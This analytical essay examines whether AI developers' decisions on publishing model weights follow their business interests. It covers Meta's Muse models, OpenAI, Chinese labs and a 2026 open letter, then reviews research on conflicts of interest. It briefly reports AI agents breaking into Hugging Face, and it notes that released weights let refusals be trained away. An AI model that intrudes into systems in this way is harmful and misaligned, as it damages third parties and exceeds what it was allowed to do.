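On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", but he cited no test result. Llama 4 had just disappointed its users, so it is very unlikely that he was responding to alarming abilities in Meta's own models. On a call with investors the same day, he added a second reason. Some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether publishing them would mainly help competitors.

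Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on a model in May, and OpenAI did the same in July, because neither could rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. This new safety evidence alone could have made a careful company more cautious that summer. Zuckerberg's own words suggest he was considering both safety and competition.

By December, Meta was turning to a model that customers would pay to use, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the model, code-named Avocado, would appear in the spring and might be closed so that Meta could sell access.

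Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason, but it says that the model was within safe limits "given its deployment context", which meant Meta's app, its website and a trial API for selected users. Part of the protection came from filters that a downloaded copy would have lacked. Meta may therefore have judged the model safe to offer in its apps but not safe to publish, which would have been a good reason to keep the weights.

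The timing favours a commercial explanation. If Bloomberg's sources were right, then four months before the launch Meta was already considering a closed model that it could sell, probably before it had final safety results. Meta also had more to hide from rivals than in the past. It said its new methods could match the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two published versions, with less than a tenth of the computing power, and competitors could have learned something by studying or distilling the weights.

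Immediate income was not the whole explanation, because Meta sold very little at first. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as mainly an in-house tool and even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6% that day. But investors may simply have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model again.

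The most innocent explanation is that Meta was only postponing the release of Muse Spark's weights. Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). A new team might reasonably watch how people used its first model before releasing the weights, since a release cannot be undone.

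### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark and small enough for a laptop, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, but did not publish them that day.

Zuckerberg said Meta was resuming the release of model weights because the new laboratory was now "up and running". He cited no new evidence that publishing them had become safer, and the AI break-in at Hugging Face in July suggested it had become riskier.

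Meta's competitive position offers a clearer explanation. In July, Meta's latest closed model still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic on a coding test, according to Fortune, and Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support. Offering the best American open model may also win customers for a company whose closed models trail its competitors'.

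But keeping its promise to publish its best model would mean giving up some revenue and data. Meta was already charging for access to Muse Spark 1.2, and it offered a cheaper rate to customers who let it train on their inputs and outputs, according to Vercel, a company that resells access to AI models. People who run the weights on their own machines pay Meta no usage fees and send it no data. Meta would lose less by publishing the model once it had a better one to sell.

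### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg defends wide access most fully in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on the same day as Glimmer. In his view, no single superintelligence could serve everyone because people disagree about what is good, so he does not want one company, government or AI to control the technology. If everyone has a comparable system, he argues, people will keep one another in check, as they do in courts, markets and elections.

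He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses. The police and armed forces would also have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

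Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. His 2024 letter made a similar argument, that large institutions could hold back small bad actors if everyone had models of the same generation. The argument therefore predates Meta's return to open weights, though it also suited Meta in 2024.

The essay's argument is strongest where the danger comes from the developers themselves. A company that controls the only powerful model can raise its price, favour its friends or refuse customers it dislikes, and the company's own monitoring for misuse would not prevent this. The essay also cites Hugging Face's use of an open model to deal with the July break-in. A repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the fix, so in the long run defenders could well gain more than attackers from the same model.

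Reaching that point may be dangerous. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in software that runs on a million computers as soon as anyone asks. The software's maker needs 10 days to publish a fix. Owners then take an average of 30 days to install it, with each remaining owner equally likely to do so on any given day. If attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, all million computers are exposed for 10 days, and about 370,000 are still exposed after 40 days. If defenders get it 100 days earlier, about 50,000 are exposed when the attackers get it.

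Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He proposes that developers give the government early versions of their models during training, so that it can protect critical systems before release. But this deliberately gives defenders a head start, which supports staged release rather than publishing a model's weights to attackers and defenders on the same day. He also warns that slowing American releases by even a month could be risky, but in this example a month greatly changes the number of exposed computers.

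In other cases the victim has no use for the attacker's tool. Someone whose classmates make fake sexual images of her gains nothing from being able to make them too. A pensioner could in theory have an AI assistant that detects fraud, but the fraudster only needs to find pensioners who have not set one up. This problem is hard to see in the lawyer example because a court gives both sides notice, a hearing and a judge. Crime victims usually get none of these before the harm occurs.

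Biology is the hardest case for the balance-of-power argument, because giving everyone the ability to design viruses would not make people immune to one another's. Zuckerberg largely sets the argument aside here. He recommends controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of medicines, which other people would have to do and pay for. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, which is a fair reason to doubt the worst forecasts. He then says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then it could not take back weights it had already published.

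The argument also does not fully support the decision, because putting AI in everybody's hands does not require publishing weights. A free app does this too, and does it better for people without powerful computers. Open weights add protection against the company that runs the app. Zuckerberg offers another form of protection, a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people ask. But Meta could not notice misuse in that mode either, so it would lose one of the main safety advantages of keeping a model closed.

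The argument would have justified releasing Llama 3.1's weights and, with a little emphasis on free apps, withholding Muse Spark's. Because it fits both decisions, it cannot explain why Meta switched from one to the other, even if Zuckerberg sincerely believes it.

### Opening one model and keeping a better one

By the time Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had two stronger models. It released the first, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September without deciding whether to publish its weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). It introduced the second, Muse Wonder, on 12 October and offers it through its API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). A fuller version is for subscribers to its coding product (Meta, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*).

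Three days later Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. It was Meta's third-best model, although Zuckerberg had promised 66 days earlier to open the best one. He had written in the August essay that even a two-month advantage over competitors was "incredibly valuable". The delay may have had other causes, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public.

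Meta also said that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. At the same time, it made the model easy to retrain. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning software for the model that was ready on the day of release. Such software is a large part of why open weights are useful, but it also makes it easier to train the model's refusals away.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by some margin, though still behind Chinese models from months earlier. He also noted that the competitors Reflection and Mistral had announced scores for new models, and that Meta published the weights of a better model before either had released its own. By early December, Amazon's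 Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open.

Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced models, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security reason is plausible, because a more capable model can do more damage. It also fits Zuckerberg's warning of July 2025. Kitson contrasts Wang's policy with Zuckerberg's recent remark that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two are compatible if Zuckerberg meant models that only their developer uses, since Meta lets customers use Muse Wonder.

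Under Habibi's theory, a company that cared only about profit would have made the same decision, because only the closed models had a lead that Meta could charge for. Muse Spark 1.2 trailed the Chinese open models, so Meta could not have charged much for it for long. Wang had said in September that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model, and Muse Wonder was better still.

European law may have given Meta another reason to publish. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the AI Act rewards this kind of split by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. That explanation fits Glimmer well but is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, whose commercial terms may disqualify it as open source.

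The model may also exceed the Act's threshold for presuming a systemic risk, which is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion fragments, roughly what Meta used to train the smaller published version of Llama 4.

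Meta could make its motives easier to judge by testing Muse Wonder as if it were going to publish the weights, and reporting the results. The tests would be run with the outer filters off and the refusals trained away. Finding dangerous capabilities would support Wang's security reason for withholding the weights. If the results were no worse than those for Muse Spark Open, the remaining reasons would be mostly commercial.

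## Whether companies' positions on open weights follow their business interests

Meta gave plausible reasons for each of its decisions, but each decision also suited its business at the time. Other developers make money in different ways. If developers' positions on open weights vary with how they make money, business interests are probably influencing at least some of those positions.

### Developers side by side

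Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Mistral signed an open letter defending open weights in July 2026, and the table takes their reasons from it.

| Developer | Main income or funding | Weights published | Kept closed | Reason given | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API | gpt-oss | Best GPT models | Wide access, with American technology as the standard | Closed after GPT-2, partly reopened in 2025 |
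| Anthropic | Subscriptions and API | No Claude model | All Claude models | Nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights | None |
| Google | Advertising and cloud | Gemma | Gemini | Access and competition | Signed the letter late |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Much of its chip software | Access and competition | None |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | Ergo | Nova | Access and competition | Opened Ergo after years of closed models |
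| Mistral | Business customers and API | Large 3 and many others | Some commercial models | Access and competition | First Large model closed, Large 3 open |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud | Most Qwen models | Several 2026 flagships | Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses | Closed its flagships, then opened one |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Investors and paid access | Their main models | Little | Wider use and shared progress | DeepSeek added a second approval in December 2026 |
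| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI | Donations and grants | Their main language models, with data and code | Little | Open research | Ai2 at first held back the larger Grover models in 2019 |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position, since hardware makers favour open weights and the leading closed developers are more sceptical. The table only partly supports this. Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral sell access to models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but also publish the weights of some of their strongest ones. Google makes most of its money from advertising, as Meta does, but kept Gemini closed while Meta was giving away Llama's weights.

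A developer's lead over its rivals explains these cases better, as Habibi's theory would predict. Companies with the best models keep their weights private, while companies that are catching up publish theirs. But the leaders in the table are all American and most of the companies catching up are Chinese, so differences in chip supply or government policy could produce the same pattern.

Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so it gains when other companies publish good ones. In July 2026 it joined an alliance that Nvidia had set up to promote open models in computer security.

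### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-2 are hard to judge partly because no internal messages about them are public, but one message about its later strategy is. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that such a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

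Someone worried about safety might also want fewer companies in the race, but Altman doesn't give that reason in the passage. The email is better evidence than a press release because he was not writing for the public. It shows that in 2022 OpenAI's chief executive saw open weights as a way to hinder competitors. But OpenAI did not publish the model at the time, so the email doesn't establish that this view decided what the company did three years later.

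In January 2025 the success of DeepSeek's R1 model put OpenAI under pressure. Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). By the end of March OpenAI had announced an open model. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that customers wanted to fine-tune models and run them on their own machines (Willison, 2025).

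OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) recommends the company's paid API to developers who need images, built-in tools or easy integration, so releasing the free models also advertised the paid ones. A venture capitalist quoted in Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* had predicted that the more developers used OpenAI's open models, the more potential customers the company would have.

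OpenAI also gave away little that rivals could learn from when it released gpt-oss. According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that the models used only publicly known design components. OpenAI was due to release GPT-5, a better model, the same month. Goldman also notes that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models, the obvious competition.

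OpenAI also had a political motive. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described AI models as "a form of soft power" and said the release was designed to align with US policy priorities. The White House had just endorsed open weights in its AI Action Plan. OpenAI may well have believed that American models would serve the world better than Chinese ones. But it adopted the policy when customers, competitors and the government all gave it reasons to, so the release is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if openness benefited the public at the company's expense.

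### Why Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers face different pressures. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, describe several motives for publishing weights.

The most commercial reason to release weights is adoption, since developers hope that people who start with a free model will later pay for products built on it. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 15.8% for American developers. It is uncertain whether these users will ever bring in enough money.

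American export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Many have responded with models that save computing power by using only some of their parameters at a time. Publishing weights lets a company with few chips reach customers it could not serve itself. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own and rely on partners or on customers' machines. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly integrated their own versions of DeepSeek's models.

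The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since 2017, and abroad it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls. It helps AI companies mostly indirectly, by training engineers and building computing centres. Z.ai has state investors, but DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, so government policy cannot fully explain Chinese companies' openness.

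Publishing a good model also earns researchers credibility abroad, and a company that keeps its models closed while its rivals publish their weights may lose users. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

None of these motives gives a developer much reason to consider harm to outsiders. Even so, Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety tests. DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report on R1, but only after releasing the weights, when the report could no longer affect the decision to release them.

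Alibaba shows how quickly a release policy can follow commercial needs. In March 2026, after the technical head of its Qwen team resigned, chief executive Eddie Wu told staff that the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). Within weeks, Alibaba released several closed models. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* quotes a person familiar with the strategy as saying that the team had focused too much on rankings and on open source, which "doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

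Alibaba earned most of its AI-related cloud income by renting out processors, and free models increase demand for those. But customers can run Qwen on anybody's processors, so Alibaba may have captured too little of the demand it created, which may explain this complaint. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, by spring Alibaba was releasing the weights of its smaller models but not its best, and it had started charging for its coding tool.

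Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In August Alibaba published the weights of a flagship Max model for the first time, a plan reported earlier in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026). Under the licence, users above a $50 million threshold must pay for Alibaba's API or negotiate a deal, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The August model was more capable than the ones Alibaba had kept closed in spring. If Alibaba had kept those models closed for fear of misuse, it should have been more reluctant to publish this one.

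### Developers without shareholders

Profit explains non-profit developers' positions on open weights least well. Ai2, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which makes its models more useful to researchers and easier for competitors to copy. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

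These organisations still have interests, since researchers want citations and institutes need donors. In 2025 Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation together pledged $152 million for Ai2's open models, so even a non-profit's openness can depend on a company that sells chips. The example of these organisations is also of limited use for judging riskier releases, because their models have been well behind the leading ones. Ai2's caution over Grover in 2019 is more informative, because Ai2 had no sales to protect when it held back the larger versions. This suggests that at least some developers withhold weights because they are worried.

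### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 developers had to take sides on open weights, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models and US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. A group of 25 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July.

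The signatories gave the usual arguments for open weights, including wider access, lower prices, outside scrutiny and less dependence on one supplier. They added that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, but asked the government to avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

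By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Amazon, OpenAI and EleutherAI signed. Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Ai2 did not, though only Anthropic gave reasons for disagreeing with the letter.

Many signatories had money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia may come to depend on users of open models to buy its chips as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. In *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Nvidia had also announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open models. 吕 interprets Microsoft's signature as a hedge, since Microsoft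 is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also sells the computing power that open models need.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the opposite interest. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap alternatives could lower what investors would pay. Both had also been warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI then signed the letter anyway. Its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. The spokesperson also called for a "national framework" to evaluate new models, but didn't explain how it would work. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over releases in general, because it had just had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol.

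### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means obtaining rules that protect a company from competitors. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Anthropic did not sign the letter, Sacks and others said it was using safety to defend its business.

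In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Such a rule could favour large companies. If testing cost $20 million, it would take 20% of the yearly revenue of a developer with $100 million in sales, but only 0.04% for one with $50 billion. The tests could also be harder for open models to pass, since a closed developer can rely on filters that a downloaded copy lacks. But if those filters prevent harm, a test that counts them is measuring a real difference in safety.

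Sacks has interests of his own. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, say they have sold much of their AI investment, but Gizmodo reports that questions about his position have continued. He has also been less certain about Anthropic's motives than his slogan suggests. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 he conceded they might be ideological rather than commercial.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July in a post published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or hostile states. He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

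Amodei instead supports limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. All three would probably help Anthropic. Chip limits slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation makes Claude harder to copy. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has the opposite interest in chip limits. Amodei's rejection of a ban is slight evidence that he isn't only following Anthropic's interests, because a ban would have helped the company too. But supporting one would also have angered customers who use several companies' models.

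Readers can judge the arguments without knowing anyone's motives. The letter's signatories are right that keeping weights secret does not make a model safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month belonged to OpenAI, and their weights were not public. The signatories' claim that defenders need open models also has some support, since Hugging Face used one in responding to the break-in.

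But the signatories discuss attack and defence only in computer security. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments would take years to reach everyone. The signatories offer no answer to this. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a poor rule for a decision that nobody can reverse. Amodei's proposal to test models before release suits such a decision better, but he acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree.

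### Telling conviction from interest

A company's public position is weak evidence of sincerity if a purely selfish company would have taken it too. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If both kinds of company would sign a public letter, seeing the company sign it shouldn't change the observer's estimate. But if a sincere company would accept a particular loss half the time and a selfish one only a tenth of the time, seeing the company accept that loss should raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50% to 83%.

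Besides accepting a cost, a company can show conviction by holding a view before that view becomes profitable or after it stops being profitable, and by applying the same standard to itself as to its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have mixed results on these tests.

**Anthropic** has accepted harm to its business, though mostly over other questions. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026 in a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Keeping its weights closed has hurt its business much less. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and that business customers were still paying premium prices. Anthropic has always sold access to closed models, so nobody has seen whether it would keep its position on open weights if its business interests changed.

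Anthropic does best on applying the same standard to itself as to others. The tests it proposes would cover Claude, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. In Massachusetts it backed a bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them. Critics say Anthropic is less consistent about copying, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books and later complained that Chinese companies were training on Claude's output. The two practices differ in law, but in both a developer uses other people's work without their consent.

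In 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit without a product, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer, according to Fortune (2024). This is good evidence that some of its leaders believed in withholding research for reasons other than sales. However, Sam Altman's change of mind about openness in 2025 suggests that business interests also mattered, because it came just as DeepSeek made openness commercially attractive.

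OpenAI also put itself at a small disadvantage when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 over security concerns, as Heise Online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports. Moonshot and Z.ai both published strong new models that month, so a company interested only in beating its rivals would have had reason to avoid even a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI has not explained what its national framework would require of open models, including its own, so it is unclear whether the company applies one standard.

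Nvidia passes none of the tests clearly. Its $26 billion is a large sum, but successful open models would increase demand for its chips, so a company acting only in its own interest might spend it too. Nvidia's business interest in openness has not changed. After the letter appeared, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software used to program its chips, and what Microsoft would do about Windows. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that other developers replied with lists of projects the two companies had already opened.

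Comparing Nvidia's position on open weights with its handling of CUDA, its proprietary software platform, is only partly fair. Nvidia asked for publishing weights to be allowed, not required, and it can consistently defend that freedom while keeping other products secret. But if openness makes technology safer and frees customers from a single supplier, the same reasoning applies to CUDA, on which many Nvidia customers depend.

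These tests rely on a handful of incidents, and about a dozen developers are too few to separate the effects of income, nationality and technical lead. The 270 signatures are weaker evidence than 270 independent ones would be, because many came from firms that buy models or sell computing power and so share the same interests.

Explanations based on business interests can also be too flexible. In July, a columnist argued in Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* that investors' need for returns made closed weights increasingly inevitable, and that Meta was unlikely to open its Muse Spark models soon. Less than three months later, Meta opened one of them, and its interests could explain that decision just as easily.

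Even if companies' positions on open weights always matched their business interests, that would not show which caused the other. People's views on open weights may come first and lead them to found or join a company that sells closed models or one that gives its models away. To isolate the effect of a financial stake, a researcher would have to assign stakes at random, which is impossible with companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia.

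## Experiments from other fields on how a stake changes a judgement

Researchers in some other fields have assigned stakes at random. They have changed who paid pollution auditors, and told students which side of a lawsuit they were on before asking them to predict what a judge would award. Others have compared drug trials funded by the drug's maker with trials of the same drug funded by others. These studies show that an assessor with a stake can slant the report, choose questions and comparisons that favour one answer, or sincerely misread the evidence.

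### Shading the report

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

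Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some of those other factories. The auditors had reported that 93% of them met the legal limit for particles from boilers, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Many of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

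| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random auditor, paid from a central fund | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories in the reform, so the reform did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest factories.

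But the experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays. Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. The reform took away the factory's choice of auditor, but it also raised the fee to 45,000 rupees and introduced the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that auditors were still understating pollution after a year of independence from the factories. But the bonus started at all the reformed factories at once, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

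### Choosing the comparison and the results to publish

An assessor can report every number honestly and still mislead people by choosing what to measure or publish. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

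Standard checks for bad methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often than in other studies. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to establish whether sponsors understate it. This gap is important when applying the evidence to the release of AI models, where the main worry is that developers will understate harm.

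Nobody assigned the sponsors at random either, and companies may fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think are better. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists this explanation alongside others that involve bias, such as giving patients a higher dose of the company's drug than of the competitor's. It also mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine was no better than a placebo.

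Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three other trials. Across all the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker had funded or otherwise taken part in the trial. The effect was larger for newer drugs and for drugs with bigger markets.

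Most of the difference came from which trials were published. If a drug is exactly as effective as its competitor and its maker runs ten honest trials, five might favour the drug by chance. If the company publishes those five and only two of the others, doctors will see the drug do better in five of seven trials. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had chosen favourable doses or patients, but could check only the features that trial reports recorded.

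The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes unfavourable trials harder to hide. Other transparency rules and habits were also changing, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

A sponsor can also have an interest in bad results. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of two diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor had paid for the trial. Sponsorship does not always inflate the measured benefit. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, reported larger benefits than sponsored ones. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared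 with 21 of 28 independent ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Misreading the evidence sincerely

People with a stake can misjudge the evidence without realising it, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis, participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and said how much someone who worked ten hours should get. They thought $30.29 was fair for somebody else but $35.24 was fair for themselves.

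People with a stake in a judgement may exaggerate just to get more money, so Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, rewarded people for accuracy. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly assigned each one to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students earned money or marks for accurately guessing what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. The plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than the defendants, on average.

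The bias was expensive, because both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and 35% of the pairs never settled. Babcock and colleagues asked another group of students to list the weaknesses of their own case first. In this group, the difference between the guesses fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were not.

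Students may be easier to sway than professionals, but *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports signs of self-serving bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Babcock and Loewenstein think the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively.

A replication weakens part of this evidence. In a 1995 version of the experiment, students who learned their role before reading the file settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, found a much smaller difference in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses favoured no effect, although they considered the replication a success. They also found that the students' biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference in settlements. The weighing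 matters more than the settlements for release decisions, because a developer assessing its own model has nobody to settle with. The developer also resembles the students who knew their role from the start, since its staff know what the company hopes to find before they see any test results.

### Why disclosure is a weak remedy

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The idea is that people who know about an adviser's stake will be suspicious of the advice.

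*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict. Advisers could also become more biased after disclosing it. They expected clients to discount their advice, which gave them a reason to exaggerate more, and they felt that the warning gave them moral permission to do so. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined these two mechanisms in more detail.

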